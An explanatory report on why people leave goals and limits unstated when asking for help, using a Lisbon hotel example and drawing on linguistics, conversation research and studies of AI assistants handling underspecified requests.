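# Why people leave their goals unstated in conversation, and what that means for AI assistants

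## What is an unstated goal, and how often do people leave one out?

An unstated goal is a goal, preference or limit that matters to the result but that the person didn't mention. People who ask for help usually leave out something the helper needs to know to get the result right. Linguists, psychologists, librarians and decision researchers were studying these gaps long before chatbots existed. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have made the problem more pressing because they answer almost any request fluently, even when the most important detail is missing.

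A person might type "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the weekend of the 12th" without mentioning that they are bringing a toddler, want a quiet street because they sleep badly, and have a budget of, say, 150 euros a night.

The typed sentence is the *request*. The *goal* is the outcome the person wants the request to bring about, here a weekend away that works for an adult and a small child. Quiet is a *preference*, because the person would like more of it but would give some up for a better location. The budget is a *limit*, so a hotel at 400 euros is no use however quiet it is. The toddler is strictly a fact about the trip, but belongs with the rest because several preferences and limits follow from it (a cot, a lift, no nightclub downstairs).

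Missing goals and missing limits cause different problems. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), compared full instructions with versions in which one kind of information was vague or absent. Without a clear goal, the agents' completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points. Without clear limits, it fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73 points. For the Lisbon traveller, the missing limit is worse because the assistant reports a confirmed booking and the traveller only sees the price later, on the card statement.

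A request is *underspecified* when it fits several outcomes that the person would not value equally. Hundreds of hotels fit the Lisbon request, but the traveller would be happy in perhaps a dozen. This definition also covers ambiguity, since "the 12th" could be this month's or next month's. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates the two: an ambiguous request leaves open which problem the person is posing, while an underspecified one poses a clear problem but lacks the information needed to solve it. The narrower definition helps explain why some gaps go unnoticed. A reader can see both readings of "the 12th" in the request, but nothing in it indicates a toddler, so an assistant can assume a single adult guest without saying so.

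In this report, *asking* means that the user composes a request unprompted, and *answering* means that the user replies to a question someone else has put. A question from the assistant, such as "Is anyone travelling with you?", is a *clarifying question* and never counts as asking. Typing the Lisbon sentence is asking, and typing "yes, a two-year-old" is answering. The distinction matters because asking may well take more effort. Whoever composes a request has to decide what to say and how to word it, and the time and mental effort this takes is the *formulation cost*. Someone who answers a question no longer has to work out what is worth mentioning.

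### Why would anyone leave out the toddler?

One ordinary explanation is that stating a goal takes effort. Someone typing on a phone with one hand may stop at the first sentence that looks like a request.

Someone booking a room may leave out a detail because they can't recall it at that moment, or because they have no budget in mind until they see prices. They may also assume the assistant already knows they need a family room because it booked one for them last summer. Or they may find the detail awkward to mention, since few people enjoy opening with how little they can spend.

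The simplest way to tell these apart is to ask a clarifying question. If the person immediately replies "oh yes, a two-year-old", they knew the detail and had just left it out. If they can't think of anything when asked "anything else I should know?" but immediately say yes to "does street noise bother you?", they had the preference but couldn't recall it without a specific prompt. If they pause for a long time even at the specific question, and their answer changes with the hotels on the screen, they probably hadn't formed a preference yet.

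If a traveler doesn't mention a toddler but answers quickly when the travel agent asks, they may have been saving effort or may have thought the toddler was obvious. Changing the effort required, the stakes or the listener can help separate these causes. If people are saving effort, they should say more when it is easier to do so (dictation instead of a phone keyboard) or when a bad result would matter more, whoever is listening. If they thought the toddler was obvious, what they say should depend on the listener. They would mention the toddler to a stranger but not to the agent who arranged last year's trip, and the agent's question would surprise them. If awkwardness is the cause, people should answer evasively ("oh, something reasonable"), and less so when they can tick a price band instead of naming a figure.

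Several of these causes can apply at once. The same traveller may not mention the toddler because it seems obvious, leave out the budget out of embarrassment, and never have thought about noise.

### The 34% figure

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) cites earlier work as showing that people who had to reproduce a full instruction in a chat window revealed all of it only 34% of the time, though the earlier work found something slightly different. The paper's own experiments use simulated users.

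The number comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which recruited 650 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants. Each person answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics or moral judgement, drawn from a pool of 396. They answered a few alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The question was on the screen while they chatted. They had to send at least one message per question and could write what they liked, but the researchers had disabled copy and paste. Participants earned five dollars, plus ten cents for each correct answer.

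GPT-4o then classified the transcripts. The 34% includes only chats in which the participant's first real message restated the question almost exactly, the chatbot gave an answer, and the participant submitted that answer. It excludes anyone who typed out the whole question but rejected the chatbot's answer, and anyone who got everything across in three messages instead of one. The share of people who passed on everything could therefore be a good deal higher. Participants who didn't restate the whole question also weren't always omitting something they needed to say, since someone who could do most of a problem might reasonably ask for only the step they were missing.

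Better evidence comes from another part of the same study, in which Chang and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o got right in all 50 attempts when given the full text, and examined more than 300 chats where participants still ended up with the wrong answer. The chatbot had given the right answer in only 36% of these chats. In 69%, the participant's opening message did not closely restate the question, though this figure would be stronger evidence alongside the same figure for chats that went well. A main source of trouble was that people asked a related but different question, such as a mathematics problem with critical information missing. On high-school mathematics, accuracy was 85% when GPT-4o received the full text and 70 to 73% when participants chatted with it.

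The design also rules out some of the explanations. Participants could not have forgotten the question, because it was on the screen, and the odds of drawing two red marbles from a bag are not an embarrassing topic. The remaining explanations are that participants wanted to save effort or misjudged what the chatbot needed. Effort is plausible because they had to retype everything by hand. When the researchers compared two pilots, chats were slightly longer and accuracy was about 3 points higher in the one that offered a ten-cent bonus. This small difference doesn't rule out a larger role for effort, since ten cents is a small incentive.

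The participants were also not asking their own questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) raises the same doubt about medical studies that give people an invented case, because people may find it easier or harder to supply context about a problem they actually have.

### Questions people really asked

Choi, Son and colleagues began *What Users Leave Unsaid* (January 2026) by collecting 86,052 questions that people had posted with pictures on nine Korean websites. The largest source was Naver KnowledgeIn, a general question-and-answer site, and others served programmers, gamers, biologists and small businesses. One user posted a picture of a ceiling fitting and asked, in effect, "how do I remove this?"

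Filtering left 653 questions. GPT-5.1 wrote an explicit version of each, using web search to find the names of games and products, and three annotators checked the results. For example, GPT-5.1 rewrote the ceiling question to be about the metal fitting that remains after someone detaches a white hook hanger. The researchers then scored models on both versions, using a short checklist for each question. They did the same with 100 English questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites.

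| Model | Korean, as posted | Korean, rewritten | English, as posted | English, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% | 44.4% | 47.6% |

Rewriting the questions added between 8 and 22 points to the scores of the six models compared in Korean. All six models are from 2025, and newer ones may fill more of the gaps unaided. Web search was no substitute for rewriting, because a search can't establish what someone meant by "this". GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the questions as posted with search, and 57.6% on the rewritten ones without it.

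Choi and colleagues don't report how many of the original 86,052 questions were incomplete, and their filters make the number impossible to work out. One filter dropped every question that existing models already answered well, which removed 87.6% of the questions that reached it, so the gains describe hard questions rather than typical ones. The English pilot had an "under-specification filter" that removed 419 of 2,876 questions, but the name doesn't make clear whether it removed the vague questions or the clear ones.

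It is also misleading to treat these gaps as things people kept to themselves, because the rewrites put into words much that the pictures already showed. The researchers also favoured questions with an accepted answer or a lot of engagement, so another reader had probably understood many of them well enough. People seem to have left things out more because their audience shared their context (the obviousness explanation) than to save keystrokes. The filters also excluded matters of taste and requests for personal advice without criteria, so they would have removed the Lisbon hotel example. The study is good evidence that missing references and circumstances hurt, but it provides little evidence about missing preferences.

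### What chat logs add

Logs of ordinary chats do include matters of taste. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, its assistant, from one week in January 2026. AI classifiers checked each conversation for eleven user habits. Users made their goal clear before asking for help in 51.1% of conversations. They gave an example of a good result in 41.1%, specified a format in 30% and a tone in 22.7%, and said who the result was for in 17.6%.

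If anything, these figures overstate how often the average user says what they want. The sample contains only conversations with several exchanges, and Anthropic suspects that it leans towards early adopters. The classifiers also looked at whole conversations, so a format that the user first mentioned in the fifth message still counts. Users refined the result as they went in 85.7% of conversations, and they probably supplied some of what was missing at the start only after seeing a draft.

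People explained themselves more when they wanted Claude to make something, such as a document or an app. The goal was clear in 64% of those conversations and 49.3% of the others. The effort explanation predicts this if the result mattered more to people in those conversations. But a request for an app may also need a stated goal more than a request for a fact does.

Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, read 1,193 conversations from two public collections and labelled them by hand. They distinguish material that the user wants processed, such as an article to summarise, from background information about the user's role, preferences or situation. Users often volunteered this background, but particularly in chatty conversations with no task, which is not where an assistant most needs it. Shelby and colleagues never saw the AI ask a user to elaborate.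 Because logs like these contain many requests from users but very few answers to clarifying questions, they cannot show how readily people would have given the background they left out if asked.

Health questions come closest to showing that people leave details out because they don't think of them. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations in large chat datasets, describes users who ask for a diagnosis or treatment first and disclose their medical history later. One asked how to bring down a lab value and only afterwards mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. This person knew the fact and could presumably have given it immediately if asked, but seems not to have realized that it mattered. That is closer to failing to bring a detail to mind than to saving effort, though the person could answer just as quickly in either case. *An Empirical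 Study of the Role of Incompleteness and Ambiguity* (2025) examined several question sets, and incomplete questions appear to be far more common in MedDialog, a collection of medical dialogues, than in the others.

All these counts share a weakness, because a missing detail is an omission only if it mattered to the person. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula has no audience to name, so not all of the 82.4% of Claude conversations without a stated audience left out something that mattered. Even a detail that did matter may be easy to guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave underspecified questions to AI research agents and found that answer quality fell for a large proportion of the questions, but not all. The agents mostly did not detect that anything was missing, perhaps because some gaps were minor enough to fill with a plausible guess.

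Researchers cannot settle either point from a log, because a traveller with no child and one who forgot to mention a child can type the same sentence about Lisbon. Asking the traveller later whether quiet mattered may suggest the idea to them for the first time.

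## Why do speakers say less than they mean?

Speaking is slower than understanding, so people leave much of what they mean for the listener to work out. This applies to speech in general, so we can expect requests to leave things out too.

People can speak at most seven or eight syllables a second. Speaking uses more than a hundred muscles, and before any of them move, the speaker has to decide what to say, find the words and fit them into a sentence. Getting from a concept to the first sound of its name takes at least 600 milliseconds, and planning a simple clause takes about a second and a half in experiments. One bit of information is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English at top speed carries about 96 bits a second, and ordinary speech in many languages carries closer to 39. Yet listeners can easily follow a recording of fast speech played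 at three times its original speed, and probably at four.

Speaking is slow compared with inferring what a speaker means, and the linguist Stephen Levinson calls this a bottleneck in production. In 2000 he wrote that "inference is cheap, articulation expensive", a phrase quoted in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* (Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson, 2011). A speaker who leaves out whatever the listener can infer avoids slow work and gives the listener only a little quick work.

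Levinson cautions that these bits measure how unpredictable the signal is, not how much it means. For example, "We have a toddler" takes about a second to say but rules out a good share of the hotels in Lisbon. The bottleneck explains why nobody can say everything, but not why someone would leave out such a short and important detail.

### Say enough, but no more than you must

The philosopher Paul Grice, lecturing in 1967, proposed that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. The linguist Laurence Horn later recast Grice's maxims as two opposed principles that limit each other. Speakers should say as much as they can (the Q-principle) but no more than they must (the R-principle).

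Listeners draw conclusions from what speakers leave unsaid. If Anna says she ate some of the biscuits, her listener concludes that she didn't eat them all, because she would have said "all" if she had (the Q-principle). If Anna says that Tom broke a finger, her listener assumes it was Tom's own finger, because speakers don't need to spell out the normal case (the R-principle).

A hotel clerk who reads "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the weekend of the 12th" can draw two conclusions. The traveller didn't mention a child, so there probably isn't one. The traveller wrote only "a hotel", so an ordinary room at an ordinary price will do. The clerk has assumed that the traveller is a typical guest, and nothing in the message would make the clerk suspect a mistake.

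Such inferences can be disastrous. In 1990 the crew of Avianca Flight 052 repeatedly told controllers that they needed priority and were running out of fuel. They never used the word "emergency", one of the fixed expressions for requesting priority landing. On Levinson's reading, the controllers took the weaker wording to mean that the situation wasn't critical. The aircraft crashed on Long Island, New York, and 73 people died.

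Horn's principles don't settle how much a speaker "must" say in a given case. That depends on what the listener already knows and on how much effort the extra words would take.

### Why efficient messages look incomplete

Piantadosi and colleagues worked out the role of the listener's knowledge. They were replying to Noam Chomsky, who had cited ambiguity as a sign that language isn't well designed for communication. They argue that any efficient communication system will look ambiguous, provided that the listener can infer something about the meaning from context.

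The argument uses Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If M is the set of things a speaker might mean, and P(m) is the probability of each, then

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

Suppose "the 12th" is equally likely to mean this month or next month. The entropy is then 1 bit. If today is the 3rd, and for this traveller that makes the nearer date 90% likely, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so knowing today's date removes more than half of the uncertainty about the month. Averaged over contexts, the uncertainty that remains once the listener knows the context, H[M|C], is always smaller than the uncertainty without it, H[M], if the context is informative. An efficient message supplies only the information that the context doesn't, so it will look ambiguous to anyone who reads it without the context.

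A researcher reading a stranger's request in the chat logs lacks its context, and may find gaps that the intended reader wouldn't have noticed. But an AI assistant often has no more context than the researcher.

Piantadosi and colleagues also argue that ambiguity lets people reuse easy words. "Run" can mean a run in baseball or a run in a pair of tights, and listeners rarely confuse them. If one of these meanings had its own longer word, speakers would do extra work every time they used it and listeners would gain almost nothing. So short, common words that are easy to pronounce should have the most meanings. In dictionaries of English, German and Dutch, shorter and more frequent word forms did have more meanings. Forms with more typical sound patterns also had more meanings in German and Dutch, but the English result was marginal and slightly opposite to the prediction once the researchers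 controlled for length and frequency.

Trott and Bergen (2022), in *Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, questioned whether the pattern reflects a drive to save speakers effort. Common words tend to have typical sound patterns, which attract more meanings even without such a drive. They therefore calculated how many homophones (words that sound the same but differ in meaning) each word form would have if meanings were spread according to sound pattern and length alone. In six languages, including Japanese and Mandarin, frequent words had fewer homophones than this baseline predicted, which suggests that languages also reduce effort for listeners. *Word Forms Reflect Trade-Offs Between Speaker Effort and Robust Listener Recognition* similarly argues that rare words need distinctive forms so that listeners can recognise them.

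These studies concern vocabularies that formed over centuries, and someone typing a request makes a different kind of choice. The mathematical argument applies better to requests, but only if working out the meaning takes little effort and both sides have similar expectations about what people mean. It doesn't show that every ambiguous message is efficient, a point *Ambiguity in language networks* (2014) also makes. Piantadosi and colleagues themselves make an exception for a system that leaves out information the context doesn't supply. The Lisbon request does this when the assistant hasn't been told about the toddler.

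### Putting numbers on the hotel request

The effort of the extra words still has to come in somewhere. Rational speech act models, which Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, review, put it on the same scale as the chance of being understood. The approach has developed rapidly over the past decade, as Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, recounts. The speaker imagines a listener and gives each possible utterance *u* a score:

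U(u) = ln P(goal | u) − C(u)

Here P(goal | u) is the probability that the listener infers the speaker's goal from *u*, C(u) is the cost of the utterance, and ln is the natural logarithm. An ideal speaker picks the utterance with the highest score. Most versions allow for some inconsistency by making the probability of picking an utterance proportional to e^(αU), where a larger α means the speaker picks the highest-scoring utterance more reliably. In the simplest models the imagined listener uses only the literal meaning of the words, but here the listener also uses what they know about the traveller.

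Suppose a traveller is writing to the travel agent who arranged last year's family holiday. The short version of the request is "Find me a hotel in Lisbon for the weekend of the 12th", and the long version adds "for me and a two-year-old, on a quiet street, under 150 euros a night". The traveller thinks the agent will understand the short version with probability 0.8 and the long one with probability 0.99, so the extra words raise the log probability of being understood by ln(0.99/0.8) = 0.21. With a new agent, whose probability of understanding the short version is only 0.5, the same words raise it by ln(0.99/0.5) = 0.68.

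If the extra words carry a penalty of 0.4 on this scale, an ideal speaker always sends the short version to the old agent and the long version to the new one. A less consistent speaker, with α = 5, sends the short version 72% of the time to the old agent and 20% of the time to the new one. At α = 1 the figures are 55% and 43%, so the speaker's choice depends much less on who is listening.

The logarithm also means that the last details add very little to the score. Raising the probability of being understood from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.01, so a speaker who already expects to be understood has almost no reason to say more.

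The probability in the formula is the speaker's own estimate. If the traveller puts the chance that the assistant will understand at 0.8, the short message gets the higher score even if the true figure is 0.05. Under the model, this is a rational choice based on a bad estimate. The model does not cover how well people make such estimates.

Two of the explanations for the unmentioned toddler correspond to terms of the same sum in the formula. Saving effort is a high C for the long version, and thinking the detail obvious is a high P for the short one. Awkwardness can also count toward C. The formula doesn't cover someone who has never thought about street noise, because they have no goal yet for the listener to recover. It also doesn't cover someone who can't bring the detail to mind, because they aren't considering the longer message.

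One weakness is that the modeller has to choose how heavily the formula penalises the speaker's effort. Almost any omission looks rational if the penalty is high enough, so the formula explains little until someone measures the effort separately or changes it on purpose. Another weakness is that the standard formula has no term for the stakes. Misunderstanding an idle question lowers the score as much as misunderstanding a non-refundable booking, unless the modeller reduces the penalty on words when more depends on the result.

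People also probably don't calculate anything like this before each sentence. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* describes the framework as ideal reasoning in an unconstrained setting, and explores the idea that speakers learn shortcuts through practice. If so, people have learned these shortcuts mostly by talking to other people, and may use them with an assistant that knows much less about them.

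### Sharing the work with the listener

This example leaves out the travel agent's replies. A traveller who cared only about keeping the first message short could type just "hotel", but the agent would write back with questions, and the traveller would end up typing the rest anyway.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied what happens when the listener can answer back. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part. Partners sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with an identical set of 12 cards showing tangrams, which are abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs to match. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the cards in a new order each time.

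One director began by describing a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the sixth round it was just "the ice skater". The other figures followed the same pattern:

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| Figures settled by one description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
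| Figures where the matcher sought more description | 36% | 3% |
| Figures where the matcher asked the director to confirm a detail | 37% | 2% |

The pairs got faster because they had agreed on a way of seeing each figure, and a couple of words were now enough to recall it. They weren't just getting careless, since they made few mistakes (2%).

A simpler explanation is that people use fewer words when there are fewer figures left to confuse. Directors did say less towards the end of each round, when only a few cards remained. But Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that the decline was 4.6 words per position in the first round and only 0.4 in the last, although the number of remaining cards shrank in the same way. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because directors averaged only eight words in the last round and had little left to cut. A straight line fitted to each round falls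 by about three-quarters in the first and a little over 40% in the last, so a difference remains, but it is much less than tenfold.

Better evidence comes from earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite. Speakers shortened their descriptions over time, but they did so less when speaking into a tape recorder than when their listeners could talk back. Repetition therefore doesn't account for the whole effect.

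Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that partners try to minimise their *joint* effort, meaning all the work both do from the start of a reference until they accept that the listener has understood it. They call this the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why speakers offer phrases they already suspect are inadequate, which someone looking only for the shortest adequate phrase would never do. Directors would say "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with a rising tone, inviting the matcher to object. Matchers helped by asking specifically about what confused them ("Putting a shoe on?") instead of just saying "What?". They also cut in when they had heard enough, as when one said "Okay" while the director was still explaining that a kneeling figure had a hook on its left side.

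Speakers could avoid much of this back-and-forth by working harder on the first attempt. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest that they often lack the time, or that a full description would be too complex to take in at once. They may also not know what the listener needs. The traveller, for example, often can't know whether the hotel search can take street noise into account. Making a rough request and waiting for questions may then take less work overall than listing everything that could matter.

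Opening with a rough request works only if the listener asks about the rest, and in the chats that Shelby and colleagues read, the assistant never did. A traveller who expects the questions a human partner would ask saves effort at the start, but has more trouble later if the assistant just books a hotel.

The principle doesn't always favour questions either. Every extra turn adds to the joint effort, and speakers generally prefer to correct themselves before anyone else has to. A traveller who knows that the toddler matters would save both sides work by mentioning it. Waiting for a question makes more sense when the traveller can't tell what the other side needs.

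The tangram study also differs from a request for help in that both students knew what they were trying to achieve, and the director had no private goals or preferences to leave out. The study is good evidence about how people settle on a description, but applying it to unstated goals is an extrapolation. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also had to infer joint effort, because they counted the director's words and both partners' moves but didn't measure how hard either was working.

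### How the medium changes the effort

Clark and Brennan (1991) write in *Grounding in Communication* that conversation partners need to believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which can fall short of perfect understanding. They call the steps by which partners reach this belief grounding. Someone about to drive to a friend's new house will check every turning, while someone making small talk at a party won't bother to confirm the street name. Grounding therefore depends on the stakes, which the rational speech act formula doesn't include.

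Clark and Brennan also list eleven costs of grounding, and describe how they vary between media:

| Cost | Who pays | How the medium matters |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation: planning what to say and how to word it | Speaker | Quick media push people towards simpler, rougher wording |
| Production: speaking or typing it | Speaker | Speech is easiest, typing harder, handwriting hardest |
| Reception: listening, reading, waiting | Listener | Listening is usually easier, except perhaps for complicated instructions |
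| Understanding: working out the meaning | Listener | Higher when clues from the context are missing, as in email |
| Start-up: getting the other person's attention | Both | Very low face to face, often high in email |
| Delay: pausing to plan or revise | Both | High in conversation, nil in letters and email |
| Asynchrony: losing precise timing | Both | Rises when partners can't see or hear each other |
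| Speaker change: handing over the turn | Both | Low face to face, high in letters and email |
| Display: pointing at or showing something | Both | Low face to face, high or prohibitive at a distance |
| Fault: making a mistake | Both | Harder to excuse in email, where the writer had time to revise |
| Repair: putting a mistake right | Both | Low in conversation, very high by letter if the other person has to start it |

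People accept some of these burdens to avoid others. On the telephone, a long silence sounds like a problem, so callers start talking before they have the whole sentence ready and fix it as they go. A letter writer can spend all afternoon on a paragraph, which is worthwhile because a misunderstanding could take a week to clear up.

The list predates AI assistants, but its closest match is what Clark and Brennan call keyboard teleconferencing, in which two people type to each other on linked screens. Someone typing to an assistant can pause without seeming rude and revise the request before sending it, which should make requests fuller than they are in speech. But typing takes more effort than talking, which should make them shorter, and Clark and Brennan note that people use more words the faster they can type. The assistant also can't frown or interrupt to ask who else is coming while the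 user is typing.

Clark and Brennan don't measure the costs or give them a common unit, so their framework doesn't show which of these effects is larger. With eleven costs to choose from, it is easy to explain either a short message or a long one after the fact. The framework is more useful for predicting what happens when one cost changes. When handing over the turn takes more time or effort, for example, people try to do more within each turn. So we should expect users to write fuller requests to an assistant that works for an hour before replying than to one that answers in seconds, if they know about the wait beforehand.

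### People also say more than they need to

One objection to the idea that speakers are simply saving words is that they often *over-specify*, or include details the listener doesn't need. For example, someone may ask for "the red mug" when there is only one mug on the table and "the mug" would do.

The tangram study has many similar cases. In the first round, directors said both what the figure resembled and which shapes it contained for 42% of the figures. For 35% of the figures, the director checked again or added another detail after the matcher had accepted the description. Directors did this for only 5% of the figures in the last round, when the pairs had good reason to trust their descriptions.

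The director seems to add a second description to raise the chance of success, because they can't tell which one will work. In an example from Piantadosi and colleagues, pilots say "Bravo" instead of "B" for the same reason. "Bravo" takes longer to say, but "B" sounds a lot like "D" over a crackling radio. Extra words make sense when the channel is noisy, mistakes are hard to repair, or the speaker isn't sure what the listener knows.

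Over-specification therefore counts against the idea that speakers always use as few words as possible, but much less against the idea that they weigh the effort of saying more against the risk of misunderstanding. However, this defence could let the economic account explain messages of any length, by attributing short ones to saving effort and long ones to caution. To be useful, the account has to predict which details people add and when. The fall in double-checking from 35% to 5% fits such a prediction, although Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs didn't set out to study over-specification.

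Saying more can also be easier. To leave out "red", the speaker has to check that there is no other mug on the table, whereas the colour is right in front of them. The same person can therefore say too much and too little in one message. A traveller with a toddler might write, "Please could you find me a nice hotel in Lisbon, Portugal, for the weekend of the 12th?" "Portugal" is unnecessary, but adding it takes no thought. The message leaves out the toddler. Adding "with a toddler" would take only three words, but the traveller would first have to realise that the choice of hotel depends on it, and a word count doesn't include that effort.

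## How do people get help without saying what they want?

A traveller who walks into a travel agency carrying a toddler doesn't have to mention the child, because the agent can see the child and will probably ask about a cot. People get a lot of help this way, since whoever is nearby can often see what they need. Leaving things out is much safer in person than in a text box.

### From asking for matches to help before anyone asks

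Kendrick and Drew (2016), in *Recruitment*, examined about 300 cases of everyday help in video recordings of friends, relatives and colleagues speaking British or American English. They use "recruitment" to mean any way one person comes to help with another's practical difficulty, whether or not anyone asked. They arrange the methods on a continuum from most to least explicit.

In one recording, Graham is with friends and has rolled a cigarette but has nothing to light it with. He asks whether anybody has a lighter, then points at a book of matches and asks Daniel to pass it. Daniel tosses him the matches. Kendrick, in *How do we get others to help us?*, describes other things a person in Graham's position could do. The table adds the possibility that Daniel acts first, and pairs each version with a different recorded case.

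| Method | Graham's cigarette | Another recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| Request | He asks Daniel for the matches (this is what happened) | Liz asks to borrow Charlotte's moisturiser |
| Report of a problem | "I need to light my cigarette" | Kerry complains about eating in front of the researchers' camera, and James offers to turn it off |
| Alert | "Damn it" | Travis says "oh god" while signing a form on his knee, and Kevin offers him a stack of papers to lean on |
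| Visible sign | He looks around for a light | Mark tilts his head at an upside-down picture, and Rachael holds the book up for him |
| Anticipation | Daniel sees him finish rolling and throws the matches | Becky gets up to answer her phone, and Shannon moves her chair out of the way |

A request obliges the other person to respond, while the other methods only give them an opportunity to help. Requests also take more thought, because the speaker has to come up with a solution. Kerry only had to complain, and James worked out what to do. Similarly, a parent who tells a travel agent "he wakes up at every noise" can leave it to the agent to think of a quiet street.

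People who make a request state a solution but usually leave out the problem. Graham never says he wants to smoke, and he doesn't need to, because Daniel can see the cigarette. Someone who says "Find me a hotel in Lisbon" also leaves out the problem.

Even face to face, signs of trouble don't always bring help. Liz rubbed her dry lip while Charlotte was turning away, and only then asked for the moisturiser. Helpers can also see a need that isn't there. When Dustin rattled the ice in his nearly empty glass, Tyler fetched him another drink. Dustin accepted it, although he seems to have been settling the ice for a last sip. Kendrick and Drew don't report how often such signs fail, so their cases show that people can get help without asking, but not how reliably.

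### Do people avoid requests because they are awkward?

People might also hint because asking is uncomfortable. The best-known account of this is Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory (1987), summarised in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026). According to the theory, everyone has a public self-image, or *face*, and a request threatens the hearer's face by imposing on them.

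Speakers can handle the threat in four ways. Suppose the traveller has a friend in Lisbon who could look for a hotel. The traveller could be blunt ("Find us a hotel"), flatter the friend ("You have such good taste, find us a hotel"), play down the imposition ("I don't suppose you'd have time to look for a hotel?") or hint ("Lisbon hotels all look the same to me"). According to the theory, the choice depends on how much power each person has, how close they are and how big the favour is.

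Politeness could explain some unstated preferences. A cot, a quiet street and a price limit each make the favour bigger, so a considerate traveller might leave out one or two. But politeness mostly changes how a request is worded, and a polite request can still be complete. "I don't suppose you'd have time to find us a quiet hotel with a cot?" is very polite and leaves out only the budget.

If requests are awkward, we would expect people to wait for an offer instead. The sociologists Harvey Sacks and Emanuel Schegloff claimed that offers are "preferred" to requests in conversation. Conversation analysts call an action "preferred" if people tend to do it promptly and plainly, and "dispreferred" if they tend to delay it and give excuses. Kendrick and Drew (2014), in *The putative preference for offers over requests*, tested the claim on 58 offers and 39 requests from British and American telephone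 calls.

In these calls, requests came most often near the beginning and offers near the end, although Schegloff had written that requests tend to come late in a conversation and had pointed to the excuses that accompany them. Gordon, for example, asks his mother to bring a letter almost as soon as she answers the phone, while a woman called Leslie takes more than thirty lines of transcript to offer a job contact to someone whose husband is out of work. Offers can be awkward too, because they imply that the other person needs help and may leave them obligated to the helper.

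Another argument was that people disguise requests as something else, but Kendrick and Drew found that people disguise offers too. One neighbour, for example, announces "a proposition" and then offers her newspaper. An offer also doesn't always make a request unnecessary. When Claire started offering to make score sheets for a bridge game, Chloe asked her to bring some anyway.

The evidence about timing is the strongest because it comes from a count of all 97 cases. The other points rest on selected examples, which can refute a universal rule but can't show which pattern is more common. Kendrick and Drew also barely address Schegloff's remaining argument, that people hold back a request until they can present it as a fair exchange. A larger problem is that a recording contains only the requests people made. Someone who found a request too embarrassing may never have called, and those who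 did call may have done so specifically to ask, which would put their requests early in the call.

Small requests don't seem to embarrass people much. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,100 occasions when someone signalled a need for help, in eight languages, including Italian and Ghana's Siwu. This happened every 2.3 minutes on average, and others complied seven times as often as they refused. But these people knew each other, and the favours were things like passing a knife.

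### How people misjudge the chance of a yes

Asking strangers for bigger favours is a better test of awkwardness. In *If you need help, just ask* (2008), Frank Flynn and Vanessa Lake compared the response people expected with the one they got. Rigoglioso (2008), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that participants had to borrow strangers' phones, get people to fill in questionnaires, or persuade students to walk at least two blocks with them towards the campus gym. They overestimated by 50% how many people they would have to approach. Volunteers raising money for a leukaemia charity made the same mistake, and also underestimated the average donation by $17.

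If participants expected to approach fifteen people and needed only ten, they overestimated the number of people by 50% but underestimated the chance of a yes by a third. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that participants underestimated the likelihood of agreement "by as much as 50%". *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, a later review by Lake, who now publishes as Vanessa Bohns, covers studies in which participants approached more than 14,000 strangers. The average underestimate was 48%.

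Flynn and Lake's explanation was that people asking for help don't realise how awkward it is to say no. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, found little support for this. In one experiment, visitors to a botanical garden could have a free instant photo if they asked a stranger to take it. The visitors predicted the stranger's reactions on scales from 0 to 10, and the 50 strangers in the analysis rated their own afterwards:

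| | Visitors' prediction | Strangers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to help | 7.45 | 8.87 |
| Inconvenience of helping | 3.21 | 0.51 |
| Discomfort of saying no | 6.74 | 4.78 |

The visitors underestimated how willing the strangers were to help and overestimated how uncomfortable a refusal would be. Zhao and Epley conclude that people underestimate how much others want to help. But taking a photo is a very small favour, and only people who had agreed to help rated the experience. Someone who has just said yes may be reluctant to report feeling cornered.

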